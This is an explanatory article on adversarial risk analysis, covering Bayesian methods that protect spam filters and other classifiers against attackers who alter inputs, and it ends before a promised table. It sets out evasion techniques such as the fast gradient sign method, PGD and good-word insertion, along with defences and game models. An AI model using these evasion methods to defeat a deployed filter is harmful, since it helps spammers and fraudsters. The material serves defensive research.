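# Adversarial risk analysis in machine learning: Bayesian protection of classifiers against attackers

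## What problem do attacks on classifiers pose, and what does adversarial risk analysis propose?

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a branch of Bayesian decision analysis that supports one party to a conflict. The analyst treats the opponent's move as random and derives its distribution from what the supported party believes about the opponent's goals, knowledge and costs. Statisticians applied ARA first to auctions and then to counterterrorism, and since 2018 a group based largely in Madrid has applied it to machine learning. The conflict in machine learning is between whoever runs a model and whoever profits from its errors, such as a spammer facing a mail filter or a fraudster facing a bank's transaction monitor. The literature calls the party that runs the model the defender ("she") and the party that manipulates the data the attacker ("he").

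### Estimating and deciding

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, and the job has two steps. First the defender uses labelled training data T to estimate p(y|x), the probability that an input with features x belongs to class y. For an email, x might record which words occur in it, and y is "spam" or "legitimate". A Bayesian does not settle on a single set of model parameters β. She keeps a probability distribution over them given the data, the posterior p(β|T), and averages her forecast over it:

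p(y|x, T) = ∫ p(y|x, β) p(β|T) dβ

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. For the second step, the defender needs a utility u(ŷ, y), a number for how good it is to answer ŷ when the truth is y. She then chooses the answer with the highest expected utility, Σ u(ŷ, y) p(y|x, T), summed over the possible classes y.

How sure a filter must be before it blocks a message depends on the utilities assigned to its decisions. The spam experiments in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) scored a filter +1 for each correct answer, −1 for each spam message it let through and −10 for each legitimate message it blocked. These scores imply that the filter should block a message only when the probability of spam exceeds 11/13, or about 85%. If blocking a legitimate message scores −1,000 instead of −10, the threshold rises to 99.8%. A spammer can therefore succeed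 with a message that still looks suspicious, as long as its estimated probability of spam stays below the threshold. This gets easier the more the defender cares about losing real mail, because the threshold is higher.

There are two ways to get p(y|x). A generative classifier estimates p(y), the share of each class, and p(x|y), the distribution of features within the class, then combines them using Bayes' rule. Naive Bayes, for years the standard spam filter, is the simplest case. It treats the words of a message as independent given the class, so p(x|y) is a product of word frequencies. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or a neural network for images, directly fits p(y|x) or only the boundary between the classes. Most predictive models are discriminative, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published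 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The difference matters for defence because a spammer who rewrites his messages changes p(x|spam) but not p(x|legitimate), and only a generative model represents p(x|spam) separately.

### What an attacker breaks

Standard machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Attackers have an incentive to break this assumption. A fraudster who finds that one huge transaction sets off the alarm will switch to several smaller ones, so the examples of fraud in the training data no longer match what he does. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for data that drift over time do not solve this problem, because they do not let the drift depend on the classifier. Spammers, for example, change their messages in response to the filter.

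In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) trained a fairly simple neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99% of them correctly. They then altered the images with a one-step attack based on the model's gradients, and accuracy fell to 62%. One altered 2 still looks like a 2 to a human reader, but the network labels it a 7.

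The second demonstration, which needs no calculus, used a naive Bayes filter and a public spam dataset. The attacker could insert a single "good word", one common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, into a spam message. The filter's accuracy fell from 89% to 76%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%, although the 50% figure varied a great deal between repetitions. Its error rate on legitimate mail did not change because the attacker had not altered any.

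Both are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input once the classifier is in use. In a poisoning attack, he tampers with the training data instead, and the harm shows up later in a model that the defender believes she trained properly.

Attacks also differ in aim. Integrity attacks try to cause particular errors, such as getting the attacker's malware labelled harmless. Availability attacks try to make the system useless to everybody, for instance by poisoning enough training data to push the error rate too high. Taxonomies also include privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data, but ARA has had little to do with those. Most work on classifiers concerns integrity and usually assumes that the attacker alters only malicious inputs. That assumption is reasonable for spam and fraud, but not for an attacker who just wants to do damage.

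The most contentious part of the classification is how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack he knows the model and its parameters. In a black-box attack he can at most send queries and see the answers. In a grey-box attack he has partial knowledge, and may know the architecture without the parameters, or the kind of data without the model. Rios Insua and colleagues consider perfect knowledge almost unheard of in practice, except among insiders. Vassilev and colleagues agree that it is a very strong assumption, but argue for making it because a defence should be tested against the worst opponent before anyone relies on it. These positions are compatible, since the first is about which attackers exist and the second is about how to run a test. Much of the disagreement over ARA comes from confusing these two questions.

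### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

The attack on the digits was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and co-workers. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, the training penalty that a model with parameters θ incurs on input x with true label y. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and moves the parameters so as to lower it. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input and moves the input so as to raise it:

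x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The method shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. It is popular because it needs only one gradient computation. It requires knowledge of θ, so it is a white-box attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) )

After each step, the projection Π maps the result back into the permitted set, typically all inputs within distance ε of the original. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the step uses the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. Madry and co-workers argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

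They also gave the standard defence its usual form. Adversarial training fits the model to the worst perturbation within the permitted distance of each training example:

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for networks of useful size, so in practice PGD approximates it repeatedly during training. This takes a lot of computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on unaltered data. Still, Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training as one of three families of defence against evasion that have proved resilient, along with randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most likely answer) and formal verification. Many more defences have failed, many of them after seeming to work against the attacks their inventors tried. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered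 inputs, and Tramèr and co-workers broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the complete defence and not only the undefended model.

The min-max formula assumes an unusual attacker. He gains exactly what the defender loses, knows θ, and can make changes up to size ε without penalty but no larger ones. Such an attacker may exist, but a spammer is different. He can add fifty words to a message, though he would rather not, and he doesn't care about the filter's overall error rate as long as his own message arrives. A model of the spammer needs to include what he gains and what he gives up, and the older, game-theoretic work began there.

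### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues gave each player a utility. The defender's was the kind described above. The attacker gained utility when a malicious input passed as innocent and lost W(x, x') for turning x into x'. In the spam experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 to him and each added word took away 1, so he would add at most twenty words to get a message through.

A naive Bayes spam filter adds up a score for each word, the log of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The attacker wants the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard in general, but rounding the scores to whole steps gives an approximate solution quickly. If the changes would cost more than a delivered message is worth to him,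 he sends the original.

Now the defender replies. She knows how he reasons, so for any message x' that arrives she can list the originals he would have turned into x', and she replaces the old estimate of p(x'|spam) with the sum

p_A(x'|spam) = Σ p(x|spam), over all x for which A(x) = x'

where A(x) is what the attacker does to x. Legitimate mail arrives as its authors wrote it, so the other half of the calculation stands. Each possible original either counts in full or does not count at all, because the defender can compute A exactly.

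The defender can do this only under the paper's assumptions. Both sides know all the costs and utilities, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The attacker also knows every probability in the filter and believes the defender is unaware of him. The defender assumes he carries out his best plan, so she always reasons exactly one step further than he does.

Under those conditions, the filter that anticipated the attacker did far better than the ordinary one. One of the two test sets, Ling-Spam, was small, with 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty of 10 for blocking real mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody attacked and all 481 when the attacker could add words. The new filter missed 93 under the same attack. When the attacker could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and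 the new one 164. In the word-adding case, the new filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one had blocked two. This is because a spammer seldom sends a message unaltered, so a suspicious-looking message without added words is more likely to be genuine.

The defense brought misses down from 481 back to 93, seemingly a full recovery, but in a sense this was guaranteed because the test used exactly the attacker the defender had assumed. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that the players were unlikely to know each other's parameters in practice. They thought a rough guess was plausible and left the effect of a wrong guess to future work.

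They had also considered the textbook solution, a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. They set it aside partly because the number of possible classifiers grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, which generally makes computing an equilibrium infeasible. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they called "highly unrealistic" here. When they let the two sides take turns for many rounds, the strategies never stabilized. The filter began flagging words that spammers borrowed from legitimate mail, spammers stopped using those words, and the filter then stopped flagging them. As this repeated, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two values.

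Later work mostly kept the game and changed the order of moves. Rios Insua and colleagues review the main versions. In the Stackelberg prediction game of Brückner and Scheffer (2011) the defender commits to her model's parameters d, the attacker observes them, and he then picks the transformation of the data that suits him best. Writing ψ_D and ψ_A for the two expected utilities, she solves

a*(d) = argmax over a of ψ_A(d, a), and then d* = argmax over d of ψ_D(d, a*(d))

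which is one optimisation nested inside another, and tractable only for fairly simple models. In the Nash prediction games that Brückner and co-workers published a year later, both sides move at once, and the work goes into finding conditions under which an equilibrium exists and is unique. The Stackelberg version resembles a white-box attack, since the attacker sees the model before he acts. The simultaneous version is closer to a black-box one.

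### Attackers conceal their aims

All these games assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Early doubts concerned what the attacker knows. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that he has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied what he could learn by sending it queries. The objection behind ARA concerns what the defender knows. In the Stackelberg game above she needs ψ_A, so she must know what a fraudster earns from a successful fraud, what the disguise costs him and how likely he thinks he is to be caught. He will not tell her, and Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, add that opponents in security work actively conceal such information, so she cannot expect to learn it by waiting.

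John Harsanyi's game-theoretic answer to this kind of ignorance gives each player a "type" that fixes his utilities and beliefs. Each player knows only his own type, and both share a prior distribution over the types. The solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player does the best he can against the others' strategies. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) reports that only one earlier paper in this field had tried this approach, a 2013 treatment of adversarial regression by Großhans and co-workers. In Rios and Rios Insua's view, the approach moves the problem to the shared prior. The defender no longer has to know the attacker's utilities, but the two must agree on the probabilities of his possible utilities and of hers, and each must know that they agree.

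*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) argues that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive advice because it assumes opponents are more ruthless and calculating than most are. Some field evidence supports this view. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. None of the attackers seem to have optimised anything; they had cropped, masked or blurred images. They may have lacked skill, or they may have sensibly chosen easy methods that worked. The study covered only one product, and its sample would have excluded attacks good enough never to be marked uncertain.

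### Advice for one side

ARA works out what the defender should do given her beliefs, rather than solving the game for both players. The idea goes back to 1982, when Kadane and Larkey, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, and separately Howard Raiffa, proposed that a player should treat the opponent's move like any other unknown, put a probability on it and maximise expected utility. In the same journal issue, Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this discards valuable information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be, which leaves open where the probabilities should come from.

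Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, supplied a procedure. The defender wants p_D(a|d), her probability that the attacker will choose a if she chooses d. To get it she writes down his decision problem as if she were advising him. She does not know his utilities or his probabilities, so she puts distributions on them; her distribution over his preferences is called a random utility. A computer then draws one set of values, solves the attacker's problem for those values, notes which attack comes out best, and repeats the exercise many times. The share of draws in which a wins is the estimate of p_D(a|d), and the defender chooses

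d* = argmax over d of ∫ ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a|d) da

The calculation thus uses Harsanyi's information about rationality again, because the attacker in each draw is perfectly rational. The defender is unsure only about which rational attacker she faces.

In an example from Rios and Rios Insua, an agency must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and potential hijackers must decide whether to attempt a hijacking, neither knowing the other's choice. If no hijacking succeeds, the outcome is worth 80 to the agency with marshals on board and 100 without, since marshals cost money. A successful hijacking is worth 0 with marshals and 10 without. The agency thinks an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 against marshals and 0.8 otherwise. If q is the probability of an attempt, the expected utility is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without them. The agency's best choice therefore depends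 on q, and marshals are better when q exceeds about 0.31.

To forecast what the hijackers will do, the agency thinks of them as being of two kinds, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. For the more common kind, a successful hijacking is worth between 50 and 100, most likely near 100; a failed one is worth nothing; and staying at home is worth between 0 and 50, most likely near 0. These hijackers put their chance of success below one half if there are marshals and above one half if there are none. The agency must also estimate how likely the hijackers think it is that there are marshals. This is difficult because it depends on what they believe about the agency's reasoning, which includes its beliefs about them, and so on indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua model these beliefs, level by level, for as long as they have information to add. They then use a distribution that expresses ignorance for the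 last level and check whether the answer is sensitive to that choice.

Naveiro and colleagues applied the procedure to classifiers in a method they named ACRA. Like Dalvi's filter, ACRA sums over possible originals, but it weights each one by the probability that the attacker would have made the change.

ARA differs less from a Bayesian game than polemicists claim, and Banks and colleagues grant that none of the standard objections to game theory is decisive. They prove that the ARA and Bayes-Nash solutions coincide when the attacker moves second and sees the defender's choice, with each random draw of the attacker's utilities and probabilities corresponding to one of Harsanyi's types. The solutions can differ in simultaneous games. In a white-box evasion attack, where the attacker sees the defender's choice before acting, the defender therefore reaches the same decision under either theory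 if she starts from the same beliefs about the attacker. ARA contributes a way to form those beliefs without assuming that he shares them.

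## How should a classifier decide when its input may have been altered?

An ordinary mail filter treats the message it receives as the one the sender first wrote. In the notation of *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), it computes p(y|X = x'), where y is the class, X is the original input and x' is what arrived. The defender needs p(y|X' = x'), the probability of the class given that x' arrived and that an attacker may have altered it. If nobody attacks, the two probabilities are equal.

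Choosing an ordinary classifier that is more accurate on clean data doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy under attack. Gallego Alcalá trained four standard filters on 4,601 emails, each reduced to the presence or absence of 54 words, and measured their accuracy before and after an attack on the spam. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was the most accurate of the four on clean mail at 94.6% and the least accurate under attack at 66.3%. Naive Bayes was the least accurate on clean mail at 89.1%, but it scored 77.4% under attack, about a percentage point more than a small neural network.

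### Deriving the rule

ACRA, the method of Naveiro and colleagues, starts from the usual principle of maximising expected utility. Write + for spam and − for legitimate mail. If the message x' arrives and the filter answers ŷ, the expected utility is

u(ŷ,+) p(+|x') + u(ŷ,−) p(−|x')

Bayes' rule turns each p(y|x') into p(y) p(x'|y) / p(x'). The denominator is the same whichever answer the filter gives, so it cannot affect the choice and drops out:

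u(ŷ,+) p(+) p(x'|+) + u(ŷ,−) p(−) p(x'|−)

The defender already has most of the terms she needs. She knows her own utilities, and a generative classifier trained on clean data gives her p(+), p(−), and the distributions p(x|+) and p(x|−) of unaltered spam and legitimate mail. Nobody tampers with legitimate mail, so p(x'|−) is the trained distribution evaluated at the message that arrived. She still lacks p(x'|+), the distribution of spam as it arrives, because the training data contain spam from before this attacker edited it.

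To get from one to the other, the defender splits p(x'|+) according to what the spammer started with:

p(x'|+) = Σₓ p(x→x'|x,+) p(x|+)

Here p(x→x'|x,+) is her probability that a spammer who holds x will turn it into x'. Substituting the sum gives the ACRA rule, which is to choose the ŷ that maximises

u(ŷ,+) p(+) Σₓ p(x→x'|x,+) p(x|+) + u(ŷ,−) p(−) p(x'|−)

Only the attack probability is new, and the defender has to forecast it because clean training data can't supply it. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) keeps this structure, treating the attacker as a random channel from x to x', and identifies computing time as the main obstacle to using it on live inputs.

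The sum runs over the possible originals, meaning every x that some feasible attack would turn into x'. If spammers can add at most one word, a message that contains ten of the 54 listed words has eleven possible originals: the message itself and the ten versions with one of those words removed. If they can add and delete words freely, all 2⁵⁴ possible messages (about 18 quadrillion) are candidates. So the defender has to make an assumption about what attackers can do before any forecasting.

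For two classes the rule reduces to a threshold. The filter flags the message as spam if

Σₓ p(x→x'|x,+) p(x|+) > [u(−,−) − u(+,−)] p(−) p(x'|−) / ( [u(+,+) − u(−,+)] p(+) )

The left side is how often spam arrives looking like x'. The right side is how often legitimate mail looks like x', scaled up if legitimate mail is more common than spam or if blocking it is the worse mistake. If attackers also edit legitimate mail, a second sum of the same kind replaces p(x'|−).

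### A filter with one word

A filter that checks for a single word illustrates the rule. Suppose 40% of incoming mail is spam and, before any tampering, the word "meeting" occurs in 10% of spam and 60% of legitimate mail. A spammer whose message lacks the word adds it with probability q, and nobody removes it. The filter scores 1 for each correct classification and 0 for each error, so its expected utility is the share of mail it classifies correctly.

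Spam that contained the word from the start makes up 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of all mail. Spam written without it makes up 0.36, and a fraction q of that moves to the other row:

| Message as it arrives | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| with the word | 0.04 + 0.36q | 0.36 |
| without the word | 0.36 − 0.36q | 0.24 |

The ACRA rule picks the larger entry in each row. Word-free mail is mostly spam as long as 0.36 − 0.36q exceeds 0.24, which means q below 1/3. Mail with the word is mostly spam once 0.04 + 0.36q exceeds 0.36, which means q above 8/9. That leaves three sensible filters:

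- Flagging only word-free mail is right with probability 0.72 − 0.36q, and is best for q below 1/3.
- Passing everything is right with probability 0.6, and is best for q between 1/3 and 8/9.
- Flagging only mail with the word is right with probability 0.28 + 0.36q, and is best for q above 8/9.

When nearly every spammer adds the word, it stops being a sign of legitimate mail and becomes a weak sign of spam. Mail without the word becomes safe, since hardly any spammer still sends it.

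Different utilities can make the attack irrelevant. With the utilities from Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiments, where blocking a legitimate message carries a penalty of 10, the threshold in the inequality above rises to 3.3 for mail without the word and 4.95 for mail with it. The left side is a probability and can't exceed 1, so this filter passes every message, whatever the value of q, because one word is never enough evidence to justify blocking.

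The example also shows a flaw in a later version of the rule. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts the rule to discriminative classifiers and to more than two classes. It averages the ordinary classifier's answer p(y|x) over the possible originals, weighting each by p(x|x'). If only spammers edit their messages, this average loses information, because the edit itself proves that the message is spam. A word-free message has just one possible original, itself, so the average comes out at 60% spam for every q, including q = 1, when all word-free mail is legitimate. Mail with the word never gets above 34%. In this example, the averaged rule therefore makes the same decisions as a filter that ignores the attack. The fix is simple because the paper's sampling algorithm already draws a label for each original it tries. Counting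 the labels of the accepted draws, instead of discarding them, gives the right probability.

### When the defender can compute the attack

Under common knowledge every attack probability becomes 0 or 1, and the ACRA rule turns into the 2004 filter of Dalvi and colleagues.

In the one-word example, the spammer believes that he faces an ordinary filter, which flags mail without the word and passes the rest. If a delivered message is worth more to him than the trouble of adding the word, he always adds it, so q = 1. The defender anticipates this and flags only mail with the word. She is right 64% of the time if he reasons as she expects. If spammers instead leave their messages alone, she is right 28% of the time, which is worse than if she flagged everything.

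ACRA permits attack probabilities between 0 and 1. Naveiro and colleagues tested it against the one-good-word attack that had cut naive Bayes to 76% accuracy and let half the spam through. Over 100 random splits of the same 4,601 emails, ACRA classified 91.9% of the attacked mail correctly, missed 18% of the spam and blocked 2% of the legitimate mail. (The published table puts the last figure at 68% for naive Bayes, evidently a slipped decimal point, because 6.8% is the value that fits the reported accuracy.)

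With two added words, the gap widened on two other spam collections. Naive Bayes missed every spam message in both, while a faster, approximate version of ACRA missed about 6% in Ling-Spam and 31% in Enron-Spam.

ACRA even did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on clean mail because, as with the 2004 filter, edits that only spammers make help distinguish spam from legitimate mail. But the comparison favors ACRA, because naive Bayes is a weak baseline (the random forest scored 94.6% on clean mail) and the simulated attacker's utilities and costs were exactly the averages of the distributions the defender had assumed for them.

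A further experiment removed part of that advantage. An attacker's choice depends on how likely he thinks the filter is to catch each version of his message, and Naveiro and colleagues let these estimates differ from the values the defender had assumed. They compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treated the assumed values as exact. When the estimates were close to the assumed values, the two filters did about equally well, though ACRA did worse if the defender had allowed for much more uncertainty than there was. When the estimates were further off, ACRA did better than the game-theoretic filter, and its accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting. But the attacker's estimates were always centred on the defender's guess, so the experiment did not test the harder case in which that guess is off in one direction, for example because the defender consistently underrates the spammer's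 confidence.

### Worst-case and equilibrium answers

A defender who prefers not to forecast q can choose the filter whose worst result is least bad, which applies the min-max logic of adversarial training to a single word. Accuracy can fall to 36% if she flags word-free mail (at q = 1) and to 28% if she flags mail with the word (at q = 0). The worst-case choice is therefore to pass all mail unfiltered, which is right 60% of the time whatever the spammer does. Randomising between the options can't improve on that guarantee.

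Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, call worst-case assumptions too pessimistic, since an attacker's objective is seldom the exact opposite of the defender's. Suppose a delivered message is worth 1 to the spammer and adding the word reduces his payoff by c, where c is between 0 and 1. If both sides know all this and move at the same time, what is the equilibrium?

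It can't consist of fixed choices. If the filter always flags word-free mail, every spammer adds the word. Then the defender does better to flag mail with the word, at which point spammers stop adding it, and the original filter is best again. The only equilibrium has both sides randomising:

- The spammer adds the word with probability 1/3. Word-free mail is then exactly half spam, and the defender gains nothing by changing how much of it she flags.
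- The defender flags word-free mail with probability c and passes all mail with the word. An unaltered message gets through with probability 1 − c, while an altered one always gets through but costs c, so the spammer is indifferent too.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove a general version of the first half. If the defender flags a type of message sometimes but not always, the attacker must send it in fixed proportion to its frequency in legitimate traffic. If the defender gains as much from catching an attack as it loses from a false alarm, the proportion here is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Legitimate mail lacks the word 40% of the time, so arriving spam must lack it 60% of the time, and solving 0.9(1 − q) = 0.6 gives q = 1/3 again. They point out that their model doesn't fit spam filtering, because their attacker keeps his reward even when he is caught. That changes the attacker's payoffs, but q depends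 on how the defender trades detections against false alarms, which stays the same.

The equilibrium is strange advice for a defender. Her flagging rate depends on the spammer's cost, c, while his attack rate depends on her utilities and the mail statistics. She therefore has to find out c, and even then she is right 60% of the time, the same as if she had passed everything. The advice also assumes that the spammer has worked through the same calculation. If he hasn't, another rule can be more accurate. For example, if c = 0.5 and the spammer never adds the word, the equilibrium filter flags half of the word-free mail and is right 66% of the time, while flagging all of it would be right 72% of the time.

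### Acting on a forecast

The Bayesian defender states a value of q and uses the best filter for that value. At q = 0.2, she flags mail without the word and expects to be right 64.8% of the time. Her probability that such a message is spam has dropped from 60% to about 55%, but that is still high enough to flag it, so she acts as the ordinary filter does. At q = 0.6, she passes everything, like the worst-case defender. At q = 0.95, she flags mail with the word.

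The table shows the share of mail that each approach classifies correctly for different true values of q. The last row shows the results if her forecast is correct.

| Approach | What it flags | q = 0 | q = 1/3 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore attacks | word-free mail | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Worst case | nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equilibrium, c = 0.5 | half of word-free mail | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
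| Bayesian, correct q | depends on q | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The Bayesian row is never beaten, but only because it assumes her forecast of q is correct, and q is hard to forecast. If she forecasts q = 0.2 and flags mail without the word, but every spammer adds it, then q is actually 1 and she is right 36% of the time instead of the 64.8% she expected. She would have been right 60% of the time if she had passed everything.

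A correct forecast gains the defender at most 12 percentage points over passing everything, while this mistake loses her 24. If she thinks that either all spammers add the word or none do, she should therefore flag word-free mail only when she puts the chance that all do below one third. Her filter may also change q, since a spammer who learns that it flags word-free mail has a reason to start adding the word.

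### One message or many

The defender will usually be unsure of q. For a single message, only the mean of her distribution for q, E(q), matters, because each filter's probability of being right is linear in q. Flagging word-free mail, for example, is right with probability 0.72 − 0.36 E(q). A defender who is certain that q is 0.3 and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 should therefore make the same decision, and both should expect to be right 61.2% of the time.

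Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argued that when no further information is available, consistency requires using the mean of an uncertain probability for a single occurrence. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, which discusses risk assessment in areas from terrorism to health, likewise finds that describing uncertainty about a probability often has no value for the decision.

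This holds for q, but not for the beliefs from which the defender derives q. A spammer adds a word only if the gain exceeds the cost, so a wider distribution over his costs or expectations can change how often he is likely to attack, and therefore change the mean. That is why the amount of uncertainty in the attacker model could affect ACRA's accuracy in the experiments.

Uncertainty about q starts to matter once the defender can learn. Suppose users report a spam message that contains the word. A defender who is certain that q is 0.3 has nothing to update, but one who gives 0 and 0.6 equal probability can learn from the report. If q were 0, 10% of spam would arrive with the word, and if q were 0.6, 64% would. Her probability for q = 0.6 therefore rises from 50% to 86%, the mean of q rises to 0.52, and she stops flagging word-free mail. If the reported message had lacked the word, the mean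 would have fallen to 0.17 and she would have kept flagging it. Howard made the same point about coins, arguing that unless you are certain a coin is fair, seeing heads must raise your probability of heads on the next toss.

With enough reports, the defender who is unsure whether the value is 0 or 0.6 will find out which is true. She will then be right 72% of the time if it is 0 and 60% if it is 0.6, or 66% on average, up from 61.2%. The defender who was certain of 0.3 stays at 61.2% if she is correct, and if she is wrong, she won't find out however many reports she receives.

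This learning assumes that q stays fixed while the defender studies it. A spammer who watches the filter can change q as soon as the filter changes, and last month's reports then no longer describe his behaviour. Naveiro and colleagues left to future work the case of repeated play, in which the defender would learn the attacker's utilities and beliefs from his past behaviour.

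## How can a defender forecast the moves of an attacker it does not know?

Naveiro and colleagues forecast the attack probabilities p(x→x'|x,+), or the single value q in the one-word filter, by applying the general ARA procedure to the spammer's decision problem.

### The spammer's decision

A spammer can send his message as it is or change it first. Write p(x') for his estimate of the chance that the filter blocks version x'. He sends the version with the highest expected utility:

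p(x') u(blocked, x') + [1 − p(x')] u(delivered, x')

The attacker's utilities depend on x' because making changes takes effort or resources. He may be unsure of p(x') himself, but the expression is linear in p(x'), so only his average estimate matters.

Naveiro and colleagues build the utilities from a gain Y, which is positive if the message gets through and negative if it doesn't, a cost B for the changes, and a coefficient ρ for his appetite for risk:

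u = exp( ρ (Y − B) )

This function curves upwards, so the spammer prefers a gamble to a certain gain equal to the gamble's average payoff. In the spam experiment, the simulated attacker loses 5 when the filter blocks his message and 0.5 when he adds a word, and his ρ is 0.5. The paper omits his gain from a delivered message, but *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático* (Naveiro Flores, 2020) gives it as 5.

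With these numbers, adding a word multiplies his utility by e^(−0.25), about 0.78, whether or not the message gets through. He therefore adds one only if the better odds of getting through would otherwise raise his expected utility by more than 28%. If he thinks the filter will block the original with probability 90%, a word that lowers this to 86% is worth adding. If he starts at 50%, the word has to lower the probability below about 36%, and if he starts below 22%, no word is worth adding. A risk-neutral spammer would require a drop of five percentage points whatever the starting probability.

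### Unknown gains and costs

The defender doesn't know any of these numbers, so she gives each a probability distribution. For the gain she uses a gamma distribution, which covers positive values. She can set its shape to m²/v and its rate to m/v, where m is her best guess and v is the variance. In the experiment m is 5 and v is 0.01, so the shape is 2,500 and the rate is 500. (The paper prints 0.002, which is the scale, or one divided by the rate.) The loss from a blocked message has the same distribution with a minus sign. The cost of a word and the risk coefficient are each uniform between 0.4 and 0.6.

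These distributions describe a defender who already knows a lot. She is about 95% sure that a delivered message is worth between 4.8 and 5.2 to the spammer. She also assigns zero probability to a cost below 0.4, so her simulated attackers will never include a spammer whose software adds words for free.

### Unknown beliefs about the filter

The spammer's estimate p(x') is harder. It lies between 0 and 1, so Naveiro and colleagues give it a beta distribution with parameters δ₁ and δ₂. If the defender's best guess at his estimate is r and her variance is v, the parameters are

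δ₁ = ( (1 − r)/v − 1/r ) r² and δ₂ = δ₁ (1/r − 1)

The variance can't be too large, or the distribution piles up at 0 or 1. To keep a single hump in between, the paper limits v to

Δ = min{ r²(1 − r)/(1 + r), r(1 − r)²/(2 − r) }

and sets v = kΔ, where k runs from 0.01 for a confident defender to 0.9 for a very unsure one. For r = 0.8, the limit Δ is about 0.027. With k = 0.1 the parameters are 47.2 and 11.8, and the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. With k = 0.9 they are 4.5 and 1.1, and the standard deviation is about 15 points.

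The limit tightens sharply near 0 and 1. At r = 0.99 the standard deviation can't exceed one percentage point, even at the largest k. When her filter puts the probability of spam near 1, the defender therefore has to assume that the spammer's estimate is near 1 too. She can't allow for the possibility that he is badly mistaken, as real spammers surely often are.

The paper sets r to the filter's own probability that the message is spam, counting every possible original at full weight. In the one-word example, spam written without the word is 0.36 of all mail, spam that had it from the start is 0.04, legitimate mail with the word is 0.36, and legitimate mail without it is 0.24. For a message with the word, r is (0.36 + 0.04) / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.36), or 53%. For a message without it, r is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24), or 60%.

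This shortcut uses r, the probability that a message is spam, in place of the probability that the filter will block it, which is what the spammer cares about. A filter that blocks everything above 50% will always block a message with r = 0.6, while one with a threshold of 85% will never block it. Using r makes sense for a spammer who can roughly judge how suspicious his message looks without knowing the threshold, but not for one who has tested the filter.

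### Simulating the attacker

The forecast for a given original x then takes four steps:

1. Draw a gain, a loss, a cost per word and a risk coefficient. Together they describe one possible spammer.
2. For each version of x that he could send, including x itself, draw his estimate that the filter will block it.
3. Calculate the expected utility of each version and record the best one.
4. Repeat K times with new draws.

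The forecast is the frequency of each version among the winners:

p(x→x'|x,+) ≈ (number of draws in which x' came out best) / K

As K grows, this share converges to the probability implied by the defender's beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues used K = 1,000. With a smaller K, some changes may never come out best in any draw, and the filter would then give them zero probability. To avoid this, they suggest adding one to every count and dividing by K plus the number of available changes.

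The paper's printed routine draws the spammer's preferences inside the loop over versions of the message. Taken literally, the routine gives him new preferences for each version he considers, which would ruin the comparison. Delivering an unaltered message is worth about 7.4 to him if ρ is 0.4 and about 20 if ρ is 0.6, a difference far larger than the effect of a word's cost. An implementation should draw the preferences once per spammer.

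The procedure gives a value for q in the one-word filter. The table shows how q, calculated with the experiment's distributions, depends on the defender's uncertainty k, with and without a cost for adding the word.

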